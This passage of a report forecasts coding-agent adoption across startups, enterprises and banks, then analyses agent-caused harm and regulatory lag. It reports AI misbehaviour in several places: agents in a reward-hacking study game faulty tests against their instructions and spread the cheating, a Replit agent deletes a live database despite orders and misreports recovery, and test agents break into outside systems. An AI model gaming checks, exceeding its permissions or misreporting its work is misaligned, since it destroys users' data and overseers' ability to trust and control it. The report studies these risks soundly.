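At a startup, a founder or the developers choose the agent, often in an afternoon, and nobody else in the company has to approve it. Customers may still influence the choice. Business customers often ask a young supplier for an independent security audit, and the auditor will examine how the supplier reviews and releases changes. A startup that sells to banks may have to follow some of a bank's rules even if it has only a dozen staff.

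Many of the boldest claims about adoption in startups come from venture investors, who own shares in the companies they describe. Public code is a more independent source. Robbes and colleagues found agents in 72% to 76% of new GitHub projects, more than twice the rate in established ones. Hobbyists and large companies start new projects too, but a startup's code is nearly always new.

Fintech is the closest category to startups in the industry table, although it also includes large payment companies. Stack Overflow attributes fintech's lead to products that depend on live data, such as prediction markets and cryptocurrency trading, but younger code and fewer layers of approval seem at least as likely to explain it. Money Forward, a Japanese financial software company, gave its engineers much of the say over which tools to adopt. According to Anthropic's customer story *Money Forward builds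 an AI-native engineering organization with Claude Code*, the company ran trials with small groups and rolled out only the tools that got strong feedback.

The companies that make coding agents have adopted them most fully. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing the code behind the company's products by January 2026. Anthropic has strong reasons to use its own product heavily and gets new models before anyone else, so its engineers' use of agents indicates what is possible at a young software company rather than what is typical.

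Cost matters more to small firms. DX sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, and its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) draws on more than 500 of its customers. The report found that small organisations pay more per developer because they lack volume discounts, but also get more output per dollar. A startup that runs short of money would probably limit its use of agents before giving them up.

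### Large enterprises

Executives at large firms buy the licences, but developers largely decide how much to use them. The job-search company Indeed raised AI adoption among its engineers from 25% to 97% without requiring anyone to use it. DX reports that Indeed wrote a self-paced course, suggested a target for finishing it, and enlisted engineering managers to encourage people. Accenture took a more top-down approach, with a deal covering tens of thousands of developers that Anthropic called its largest deployment. Developers do not always use the tool their firm officially chooses. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, yet Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code had spread widely through the company's main engineering teams.

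Before a purchase, the firm's security staff usually check where the supplier will process the code and whether the supplier will train models on it, and lawyers check the contract. These checks seem to be a smaller obstacle than they were for the cloud. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of full-stack developers disagreed that IT or security policy was a barrier to using agents. The share of respondents who called cost a barrier fell from 53% to 38% in a year. Developers whose employers ban agents may have been less likely to answer a survey about them, so these results probably understate the obstacles somewhat.

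Depth of adoption is rising quickly. Among DX's customers, AI wrote 24% of code in the last quarter of 2025, 34% in the next and 52% in the second quarter of 2026. The latest figure may not mean that large firms have passed the halfway mark for routine delegation, because it measures code rather than delegation and may include lines that developers accepted one at a time from an assistant. DX also concedes that its customers are firms that have invested in measuring productivity, which are unlikely to be typical.

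Code review is changing more slowly. At Dropbox, agents examine each commit and rate its risk, and the developer and reviewer decide what to do. A firm with such ratings could easily let the lowest-risk changes through without human review.

### How banks control coding agents

Nearly every large bank now buys AI. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 as customers. This doesn't show how banks write software, because a customer may only be using Claude for tasks like sorting email, as Barclays does with about 120,000 messages a day. Banks' rules for coding agents are more informative, and they vary considerably.

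Goldman Sachs opened its AI coding tools to almost all staff and later restricted them. For months its traders and bankers used Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools to watch clients' trading flows, model positions, and produce text and charts. In July 2026 Marco Argenti, the chief information officer, praised these "vibe coders", people who build software by describing it to an AI. Engineers then did the "hardening" of their prototypes, making them safe and reliable enough for real use. Cornelißen's *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reports that the bank updated its internal guidance in October to reserve the advanced tools for engineers and "strats", the quantitative specialists who work between trading and technology. The bank has about 12,000 engineers, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026).

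The bank's spokesman said only that, after a period of experimentation, it gives tools to the people best suited to use them, considering productivity and risk. A senior developer there told Butcher, in *As Goldman Sachs restricts vibe coding, developers express how annoying it is*, that staff had built hundreds of tools, many of them useful. Some raised questions about sensitive data, and some belonged to one salesperson or trader but might circulate around a whole team. The developer also described "massive pushback" against the restriction. It is unclear what has happened to the tools people had already built.

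A senior developer at JPMorgan described a similar problem to Butcher. People outside the technology department build whole products with AI but leave out log-in checks, access rights, thorough testing and the steps for releasing the software. Engineers then have to explain why the product can't go live. This is another form of the review bottleneck, because the agent saves traders time but makes more work for engineers. Harrison (2026), in *Goldman's shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, expects more institutions to take such tools away from traders and bankers.

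Goldman's lawyers had already narrowed access once, earlier in 2026, when its bankers in Hong Kong lost Claude. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* attributes the cutoff to a strict reading of the bank's contract with Anthropic. A forecast in which adoption can only rise would miss both reversals, although neither seems to have reduced use among Goldman's main body of engineers.

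Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG), a Japanese bank, objected to Claude Code's harness, the program around the model. According to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*, the tool was so good at getting information that it got past the bank's security and compliance rules. MUFG built its own version and keeps a person involved in all its AI tools. It had no general objection to outside suppliers, and OpenAI (2026) reported that the bank had given ChatGPT Enterprise to about 35,000 employees by May 2026.

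BNY, an American bank, lets staff across the company build tools but has them build on one platform. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that the bank runs more than 400 AI-enabled tools and applications through this platform, Eliza, which it controls. A shared platform generally lets a bank set access to data once and keep a record of what each tool does. That should make it easier to manage the kind of "proliferation" the senior developer at Goldman described, in which some tools are owned by individuals.

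More than 15,000 Deutsche Bank developers have coding assistants, and they are personally responsible for the code they commit. In *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking* (2026), the bank rules out deploying AI-generated code without review. It says developers at first took only selected suggestions, but newer models now handle whole design and coding problems. Denis Roux, chief information officer of its investment bank, said in The Star's *AI cuts tech project times from years to months* (2026) that some two-year projects now take three to six months. He declined to quantify the overall effect, and the bank is watching its computing costs. According to the same article, the bank's 9,000 technology staff in India make up about 45% of its worldwide total. That implies roughly 20,000 technology staff, so the assistants probably reach most of the bank's developers.

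Barclays is the only one of the five with a public timetable. PYMNTS's *Barclays Accelerates AI Rollout With Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reported on 1 October that the bank expected half of its developers to be using Claude Code by the end of the year. Bacudo's *Barclays expands Anthropic's Claude across bank operations* (2026) says the rollout should extend to most software engineers in 2027. Barclays also uses Claude to modernise its older systems.

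At a bank, technology chiefs, risk managers and lawyers therefore have to approve the users, the supplier's contract, the data an agent can reach and how its code gets into live systems. Banks are even more cautious about agents that act on accounts. 商傳媒 reports that Bank of America limits agents' access to customers' deposits and that Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in to accounts or trading. Suppliers, however, are pushing for more autonomy. Ni (2026) reports in *'Stop prompting, start delegating'* that Anthropic's head of banking told a New York conference that agents would work autonomously alongside employees.

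### Health care, government and energy

Health care has fewer detailed public accounts of adoption than banking, so its forecast has to rely on the banks' experience and on health care regulation. An American hospital must have a privacy agreement with any supplier that handles patient data on its behalf, and an agent could come across such data in a log or a test file. Medical device makers face heavier demands. They may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration if a change to approved software could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and they must keep records linking each requirement to the tests that check it. An agent can draft those records quickly, but the company remains responsible for them.

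Government has a better documented case, although it concerns the assistants that came before agents. From November 2024 to February 2025, the British government gave AI coding assistants to more than 1,000 technical staff in about 50 departments. The staff estimated that the tools saved them 56 minutes a day, and they used only about 15% of the generated code without editing it. The time estimate may be too high, because developers in METR's first trial believed they were faster while working more slowly. The low share of unedited code is better evidence, and it suggests that staff checked the results closely.

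In the United States, an agent that runs on a supplier's servers generally needs the same FedRAMP security approval as other cloud services before a federal agency can adopt it. Some staff will start using agents before approval, as they did with cloud services. The 35% of government respondents who used agents daily in April 2026 may include some whose agencies had not approved any.

Energy's 17% is the lowest figure in the table. Much of the industry's software controls physical equipment, where a mistake can cut off supply or injure someone. That may explain the gap, though a small sample may also have exaggerated it.

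### Where the old order already fails

Software firms moved to the cloud early, and banks moved their core systems last. Agent adoption is not following that order closely. Daily use in banking equals that in retail and is no lower than in computer systems design, whose firms build software for others. Fintech companies, which are subject to financial rules, use agents more than software firms do.

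Spending has also departed from the old pattern. Among DX's customers, the median traditional company, such as a retailer or manufacturer, spent about $4,300 on AI in the third quarter of 2025, three times as much as the median technology company. By the second quarter of 2026, the two spent about the same, $43,000 and $45,000. The technology companies may still spend more per developer, because the two groups may differ in size.

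Agents may also change the order in which banks modernize their systems. Banks left their oldest systems until the end of the move to the cloud because nobody fully understood them. Agents can read and explain old code, which makes those systems an attractive place to start, and Barclays is already using Claude on them. But reading a ledger's code is much safer than changing it, and after TSB's failed migration, banks will probably keep people in charge of the final switch.

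The old order of adoption, with startups first and regulated firms last, still holds for unreviewed changes. A startup can choose to merge code without review, while Deutsche Bank forbids deploying it that way. The grid therefore gives the three kinds of firm similar dates for weekly use but very different dates for dropping review.

### The forecast grid

The dates below are this report's own estimates. Each range should have roughly an 80% chance of containing the date when that kind of firm reaches the threshold. "2026" includes the possibility that the threshold has already been reached.

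| Kind of firm | Level | Date range | Earlier tool | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | Weekly use | 2026–2027 | Code editors | Fewer than 80% of their developers use agents weekly at the start of 2028 |
| Startups | Routine delegation | 2026–2028 | Continuous integration (CI) | Agents produce fewer than half of merged changes in young companies' projects at the end of 2028 |
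| Startups | No human review | 2026–2030 | CI | People still read more than three-quarters of changes at the end of 2030 |
| Large enterprises | Weekly use | 2027–2029 | Code editors | Use is already above 80% at the end of 2026, or still below it in 2030 |
| Large enterprises | Routine delegation | 2027–2031 | CI | Company records show agents completing half of changes before 2027, or less than half in 2032 |
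| Large enterprises | No human review | 2028–2033 | CI, plus time for approval | A quarter of changes go unread before 2028, or most large firms still require a human reviewer for every change in 2034 |
| Regulated firms | Weekly use | 2027–2030 | Code editors | Use passes 80% before 2027, or is still below it in 2031 |
| Regulated firms | Routine delegation | 2028–2034 | CI, plus time for approval | Agents complete half of changes across banks before 2028, or less than half in 2035 |
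| Regulated firms | No human review | 2029–2037 | Cloud computing | A quarter of changes go unread before 2029, or supervisors still expect a person to approve every change in 2038 |

Whether the weekly-use forecasts come true depends on which survey is used to check them. JetBrains already found 90% weekly use among professional developers in mid-2026, which would put large enterprises, and probably banks, past the threshold. The forecasts are based on Stack Overflow's lower figures, so they should be checked against a repeat of its question.

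The forecast for routine delegation starts from the 21% to 30% of public pull requests that carried an agent's mark in October 2026. That share would reach 50% in late 2027 if it started at 30% and followed the fastest slope calculated for CI, 0.84 a year, or in mid-2031 if it started at 21% and followed the slowest, 0.28. Startups should get there earlier because their code is newer. The forecast for regulated firms adds one to three years for approvals, which took 12 to 18 months in FedRAMP's early years.

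In Amplifying's sample, about 56% of merged agent pull requests had no second human reviewer. Multiplying that by agents' share of pull requests suggests that nobody reads 12% to 17% of all changes. This is probably too high, because some developers will have read their agent's code before submitting it. If the share of unread changes grew at CI's slopes, it would reach a quarter in public projects between mid-2027 and early 2030. Large firms would again take one to three years longer, since many require a second person's approval.

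The last row is based on cloud adoption. Capital One took six years to get from its first cloud projects to its core systems, and other banks took more than ten. Adding those periods to 2025, when agents became common, gives a range from 2031 to some time after 2035. The range in the table starts two years earlier because minor fixes far from the ledger could make up a quarter of changes. It stays wide at the late end because a serious failure could lead banks to add reviewers.

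A failure of that kind, or a sudden jump in what models can do, would move most of the dates at once, so if one of the nine ranges misses badly, several others probably will too.

### Working out one cell

The most direct evidence is for weekly use in regulated firms. Banking can represent these firms because its daily use is close to that of health care and government.

1. In April 2026, 31% of Stack Overflow's banking respondents used agents daily. Across all respondents, 37% used them daily and 50% at least weekly. If the same ratio holds in banks, weekly use there was 31 × 50/37, or about 42%.
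2. The log-odds are ln(42/58) = −0.32 at 42% and ln(80/20) = 1.39 at 80%, so banks have 1.71 to go.
3. Visual Studio Code spread with a slope of 0.70 a year. At that pace the rise takes 1.71/0.70, or 2.4 years, and ends in autumn 2028. This is the central estimate.
4. Agents' own recent slope of 1.3 would bring the date forward to August 2027. Git's later slope of 0.41 would push it back to mid-2030.

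Sampling error has nearly as large an effect. If 40 people answered for banking, the true daily figure could be anywhere from 17% to 45%. At the editor's slope, 17% puts the date at about the end of 2029, and 45% puts it at about August 2027. With a ceiling of 90%, meaning a tenth of bank developers never use agents, the central estimate slips to mid-2029. All of these dates fall between 2027 and 2030, but two errors in the same direction could put the true date outside that range.

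Barclays' rollout targets provide a check on the forecast from outside the survey. The central estimate implies that 54% of bank developers will use agents weekly at the end of 2026, and 70% a year later. Barclays expects half of its engineers to be using Claude Code by the end of 2026 and most of them during 2027. The match is encouraging, but Barclays' target does not cover other agents or specify how often a developer has to use Claude Code. Barclays may also be ahead of other banks, since a bank that expects to lag has little reason to announce a timetable.

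## Finding where safety failures concentrate

The forecast grid estimates when each kind of firm may stop reading its agents' work. An insurer also needs to know where the resulting errors will do the most harm. Adoption figures are a poor guide to that because they don't measure how much authority each firm delegates to its agents.

### A rule for expected harm

A rough working rule multiplies four quantities:

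expected harm = W × A × M × D

- W is the number of changes and other actions that agents carry out in a period.
- A is the share of them that takes effect without a person checking it. An approval that nobody thought about counts as no approval.
- M is the chance that such an action contains an error that the automatic checks miss.
- D is the average damage from an error that gets through.

Suppose a startup's agents make 200 changes a month. 80% take effect without anyone reading them, 2% of those contain an error that the tests miss, and the average error costs $1,000. The expected harm is 200 × 0.8 × 0.02 × $1,000, or $3,200 a month. Suppose a bank's agents make 5,000 changes a month. Only 1% take effect unread and only 1% of those contain a missed error, but the average error costs $500,000, so the expected harm is $250,000 a month. These figures are invented, but they show how a cautious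 firm can face more expected harm than a careless one.

Breadth of adoption affects only W, and only partly determines it. Both W and A could grow severalfold over the next few years while the adoption rate barely changes.

The rule works better for a single team than for a whole industry. For example, two teams might do equal amounts of agent work. One reads none of its changes, and its tests miss an error in 10% of them. The other reads every change, and its tests miss nothing. Harmful changes make up 5% of their combined work, but multiplying the averages (half the work unread, 5% with a missed error) gives only 2.5%. Teams that skip review probably tend to have weak tests, so multiplying industry averages will usually underestimate the harm.

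### How the earlier tools failed

Because Git keeps a project's whole history, a password that a developer commits by accident stays in that history even after they delete it. In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) measured how often developers accidentally commit the keys that give programs access to online services. They monitored new public files on GitHub for nearly six months from October 2017 and searched a snapshot of 3.4 million projects. In total, they found about 200,000 different keys in more than 100,000 projects. About 1.5% of the projects in the snapshot contained at least one key.

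After 16 days, 81% of the leaked keys that Meli and colleagues were monitoring were still in place, and none of the developers who removed a key had also erased it from the repository's history. The study undercounted leaks because it searched only for private key files and the keys of 11 online platforms.

The best-known failure involving an IDE came in 2015, when app developers, mostly in China, downloaded unofficial copies of Apple's Xcode. The copies added malicious code to every app built with them. According to Apple emails that became public in a 2021 court case, this affected 128 million users.

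The clearest case in CI is Codecov, whose tool runs inside customers' CI pipelines and measures how much of a program its tests cover. In early 2021 an attacker altered one of its scripts to also copy out each pipeline's settings, where teams commonly keep passwords and keys. The altered version reached all the script's users, including those who ran it through three popular CI services (Codecov, 2021). The company learned of the change on 1 April, about two months after the attacker made it. It had about 29,000 customers, though not all of them used the script.

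The example for cloud computing is Capital One's 2019 breach. An outsider exploited a configuration mistake and reached customer data that the bank kept in Amazon's cloud, involving more than 106 million accounts according to Banking Dive. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million. According to the OCC's announcement (2020), the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before moving major operations to the cloud, and was then slow to correct the problem. Fox Rothschild (2020), a law firm, lists weak network security and inadequate protection against data loss among the regulator's findings.

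Capital One moved to the cloud early for a bank, but the breach came roughly four years after the move. *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020), a summary by another law firm, Willkie, dates the move to about 2015. The bank had moved its systems faster than it built the controls around them, and adopting late would not have protected a bank that did the same.

In both the Codecov and Xcode cases, a single compromised product passed the harm to all its users at once, regardless of when they had adopted it. The leaked keys came from ordinary developers, and more than nine in ten came from projects where a single owner held the key. None of the four failures points to late adopters in particular, but four famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample.

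For agents, this makes a supplier's market share a risk factor. A serious fault in a product as widely used as Claude Code would affect careful and careless firms at the same time, so an insurer that applied the rule to each firm separately would underestimate the harm.

### More code, and more unstable releases

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of what happens to a project's code after it adopts an agent. The researchers identified 806 GitHub projects that had added configuration files for Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The typical project had three contributors. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but were similar in programming language, age and recent activity. To remove trends affecting all projects, they subtracted the monthly change in the comparison group from the monthly change in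 the adopters.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Their code also had lasting increases of 30% in warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, and 42% in a measure of how hard the code is to follow.

After adjusting for how much each code base had grown, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, so the extra warnings don't show that individual lines got worse. In terms of the rule, Cursor mainly raised W. Complexity was still 9% higher after the adjustment, so Cursor may also have raised M a little, because reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes in code they find hard to follow.

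The study has limits. SonarQube's warnings include false alarms, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the effect of AI look smaller. The agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and volunteers on open-source projects may check code less thoroughly than a company would.

Evidence from companies supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the report on the 2025 DORA survey, scored respondents on how much they relied on AI, how far they trusted it and how readily they turned to it. Among people in similar circumstances, those with higher scores reported faster delivery but also more unstable releases, meaning more changes that broke something or needed an unplanned fix. In 2024, AI use was also associated with more instability, but with slower delivery.

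A survey taken at one point in time can't show that AI caused the instability, and most of these respondents never used AI in agent mode. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, suggest that AI increases the number of changes, and that teams without strong automated tests and fast feedback cannot handle them. This fits what He and colleagues found, that problems grew with the volume of code.

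In the second quarter of 2026, DX found that some firms' change failure rate had moved by as much as three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. This rate is the share of changes that cause a problem needing immediate repair. It also fluctuated before AI, but by less. A firm that went from 4% to 7% while releasing 60% more often would have 2.8 times as many failures. Other firms improved, so an average across firms would hide most of these changes.

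Even the benchmark is uncertain, since only about 17% of respondents to the DORA survey reported a failure rate of 4% or lower, and 38% reported more than 16%. An insurer who wants to know whether agents have made a client's releases riskier should therefore compare the client's failure rate with its own earlier rate.

### Security flaws and the checks that miss them

Estimates of how often AI-written code contains a security flaw range from about 12% to 100% of the samples tested. The lowest estimates come from real projects. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that their developers attributed to AI, in which 12.1% of the Python files had at least one recognised weakness. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a scanner found that 104 of 675 agent pull requests dealing with security (15.4%) introduced at least one new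 problem.

Laboratory tests give higher figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which used a mathematical solver to prove whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, the rate was 55.8%. Laboratory rates are higher partly because test designers tend to choose tasks where security matters, and because scanners overlook flaws in real projects.

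Few of these studies report how often people make the same mistakes. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites one that does, an analysis by CodeRabbit that found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it gains if customers worry about AI-written code. Even if that figure is accurate, it matters less than the growth in the amount of code or in the share that nobody reads.

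The evidence about M is more worrying. *Broken by Default* also ran six standard scanning tools on the same code. Together they flagged only 7.6% of the samples and missed 97.8% of the flaws that the solver had proved. Telling the models to write secure code lowered the flaw rate by only four percentage points. A firm that replaced its human reviewers with these scanners would have almost no protection against such flaws.

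Models did much better as reviewers than as writers. When asked to review their own work, they spotted 70 of 89 proven flaws (78.7%). A firm could therefore cut M considerably by having an agent review every change, and many already do. But these reviews would still miss about a fifth of flaws, so they give less protection than they seem to if W is growing several times over.

### Errors that spread

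The rule treats errors as independent, but two studies from November 2026 show that an agent's error, or an old human one, can lead to more errors.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same programming task twice, changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. In their more realistic test, which used 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was insecure. In a second test, agents had to write a new web application in a folder that already held unrelated applications. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was only 3.4% lower. Agents seem to copy a flaw mainly when they are looking for a pattern to follow.

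The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem affects newer models too. Warning the agents about the existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. When asked afterwards to check their code, they recognised the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Sun and colleagues also note that newer models introduce fewer flaws overall. Old code bases stand to suffer most because they have the most mistakes to copy, and large and regulated firms own most of the old code.

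*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating, involving 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code designed only to pass, which its instructions forbade.

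When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

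Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record later cheated too. The rejected code still showed them something that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and two cut it to 2.

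The results don't show that cheating will spread through every firm that runs many agents, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem contained a faulty test, which real projects may seldom have. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, although in smaller experiments cheating did carry over from one problem to another within a single conversation. A firm that uses several agents on one code base should still keep each agent's rejected work hidden from the others, because an unread change can affect many later ones.

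### Losses without an attacker

Code usually goes through tests or review before it reaches customers, but when an agent has direct access to live systems, a mistaken command takes effect at once. In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

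In April 2026, a startup called PocketOS suffered a similar but more serious loss. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that an agent erased three months of its customer data in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and the Claude Opus model among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Both views can be right, since the rule depends on both what the agent did and what somebody had allowed it to do.

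Firms outside the software industry have also reported losses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that deleted files after mishandling links between folders. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it has reason to search hard for such cases.

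In these cases W was tiny, often a single command, and the harm came from A and D. A firm can reduce both without using agents less, by keeping agents away from live data or keeping backups that agents cannot reach. Studies of code quality would not have detected any of these losses.

### Four places to look

The table applies the rule to four places where failures might concentrate. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured all four quantities in any of these places.

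| Place | Amount of agent work | Share that takes effect unread | Chance that checks miss an error | Damage per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firms with few checks | Small per firm, but many firms | High | High | Usually limited to the firm and its customers |
| Staff outside engineering who build software | Small but growing | Very high | Very high | Depends on what data they can reach |
| Large firms with overloaded reviewers | Largest | Low but rising | Moderate | High |
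| AI developers | Large, and ahead of everyone else | High in some tests | Moderate | Can reach outsiders and every customer |

New firms account for many of the published accidents, partly because they have few safeguards between an agent and their customers' data. Their losses are usually too small to worry a regulator, although they can easily ruin the firm. The exception is a startup that supplies many other companies. Codecov was small, but its failure mattered because thousands of larger companies had given it access to their pipelines. An insurer should therefore ask a startup both how many people it employs and who depends on its software.

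Staff outside engineering have the weakest checks. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for scripts an office worker might use to automate a routine task. Every script contained flaws that an attacker could exploit, and more than half of the 17 types of flaw appeared in scripts from all three. The study tested chatbots rather than agents, and because another AI system judged the results, "every" may be too strong. But an office worker who can't read code has no way to find even an obvious flaw. Lemkin's loss belongs in this group as much as with the startups. Banks that have restricted these tools to engineers are lowering M, though they are probably giving up some useful software.

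Large firms probably account for the most expected harm in total, though the evidence is indirect. They do the most work, hold the most sensitive data and own the old code whose flaws agents copy. They rely on human review for protection, and review capacity is already short. DX found that the typical pull request had nearly doubled in size in a year, that developers were 6.1% less confident that a change would not break something, and that firms were taking longer to recover from failed releases. Financial firms reported the highest software quality of any industry and delivered the fewest changes per engineer, so the slowest firms may for now be among the safest. Health care firms delivered the most changes per engineer but ranked near the low end for quality, and their errors could affect patients.

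There are few AI developers, but their agents have caused the most serious known incidents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during similar tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and Capital One's breach also began with a misconfigured boundary.

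These tests were designed to make agents attack computer systems, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do so. They do show that the firms with the most expertise can fail to contain their own agents, and that those agents can harm outsiders who never chose to use them.

AI developers are also the shared suppliers. In March 2026, a packaging mistake in a Claude Code update exposed about 512,000 lines of the product's source code, according to *VibeGuard*. The paper attributes the mistake to a configuration error, made worse by a known bug in the tool that built the package. It also notes that AI had written almost all of Claude Code, though nobody has shown that an agent made the mistake. The leak hurt Anthropic more than its customers, but a worse mistake in an update would reach customers the same way.

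### Missing reports and missing denominators

Nobody knows how often agents cause harm. The published cases depend on who chooses to disclose them. Crane described his loss on social media, and AI developers publish reviews of some of their incidents. A large retailer whose agent corrupted its stock records would have good reason to fix the problem quietly. This makes startups and AI developers look more dangerous than large firms, perhaps by a wide margin.

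Faults in code are even easier to miss. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched public GitHub records for commits whose messages described fixing a problem and blamed one of 17 AI tools for it. The search covered years of activity but found only 914 candidates, which the researchers had to check by hand. Most developers who fix a bug don't record who or what wrote it, and often they can't tell. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that human and AI-written code are usually mixed and that developers don't always say when they have used AI, so AI-written code is difficult to track once it is in a project.

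Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much work agents did. Dividing Cyera's 188 cases by a year of agents' pull requests on GitHub, at the June 2026 pace of 17 million a month, gives just under one case per million. That figure is almost meaningless, because many of the known losses involved no pull request and the count omits every case that a firm kept private. The number of changes made by agents is also uncertain, because many have no visible sign that an agent made them.

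Meli and colleagues could calculate a rate for leaked keys because both the keys and the projects were public. For coding agents, suppliers have much of the usage data needed for the denominator, since most requests pass through their servers. Anthropic, for example, has published how often users approve Claude Code's actions. But suppliers rarely see the damage, which tends to appear later in customers' own systems, so a reliable failure rate would need records from both suppliers and customers.

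## Judging whether regulation can keep pace

Regulators could order suppliers and their customers to hand over the records needed to calculate a reliable failure rate. The history of an earlier tool can help estimate how soon they might do so. Cloud computing in finance is the best case because regulators have already imposed penalties under its rules. The useful measure is how many years passed between wide use of the technology and the first official guidance, the first binding rule, and the first penalty under that rule.

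### How far rules trailed the cloud in finance

The calculation needs a date for wide use, but nobody has a good one for banks, which Eurostat's cloud survey leaves out. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, described banks as investing significantly in the cloud in its July 2018 *EBA Report on the impact of FinTech on institutions' business models*. The report gave no percentage and placed newer technologies in general at a mostly exploratory stage.

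Two stand-ins give very different dates. Large EU firms outside finance passed 50% cloud adoption around late 2016. The Euro Banking Association, an industry body, wrote *The business relevance of cloud adoption* (2025) with Microsoft and the consultancy Capgemini. The paper dates the rapid shift among financial firms to only after 2021, and cites a Capgemini survey in which over 90% of banks were "on their way" to the cloud by 2023. Both companies make money when banks move, and a bank could count as "on its way" after moving very little. The table uses both dates.

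| Step | Date | Counting from late 2016 | Counting from early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance on cloud use by banks applies | July 2018 | 1½ years after | 2½ years before |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act applies | January 2025 | 8 years after | 4 years after |
| EU supervisors name the first critical technology suppliers | November 2025 | 9 years after | 5 years after |
| UK regulators begin to oversee the first suppliers | July 2026 | 9½ years after | 5½ years after |
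| An Austrian fine under the Digital Operational Resilience Act | July 2026 | 9½ years after | 5½ years after |

Guidance arrived early or only a little late, while binding rules took at least four years on either count.

General guidelines on outsourcing dated from December 2006, the year Amazon began renting out computing, and supervisors in every country applied them to the cloud. The European Banking Authority's *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017) called that framework outdated. The Authority's survey of September 2015, with later additions, found cloud-specific rules in 12 countries and none in 14. The Authority consulted for three months in 2017, received 47 responses and published the recommendations in December. They applied from July 2018, 13 months after the consultation began and nearly three years after the survey.

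Banks told the Authority that uncertainty about what supervisors expected was keeping them off the cloud. The delay in issuing guidance therefore probably slowed cloud adoption, at least among cautious banks.

The binding law took much longer. The European Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act in September 2020, and it applied from 17 January 2025, four years and four months later. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how supervisors needed another ten months to collect firms' contract registers and identify the critical suppliers. In one early penalty, the Austrian regulator FMA fined Western Union International Bank €42,000 for repeatedly reporting major incidents late. PYMNTS's *Western Union Pulls Plug on Digital Banking Service* dates the announcement to 14 July. Other countries may have issued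 fines sooner. The Austrian fine was for late reporting, so it is weak evidence that the law has changed how anyone uses the cloud.

The law has at least produced a count of failures. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Nobody has a comparable figure for coding agents.

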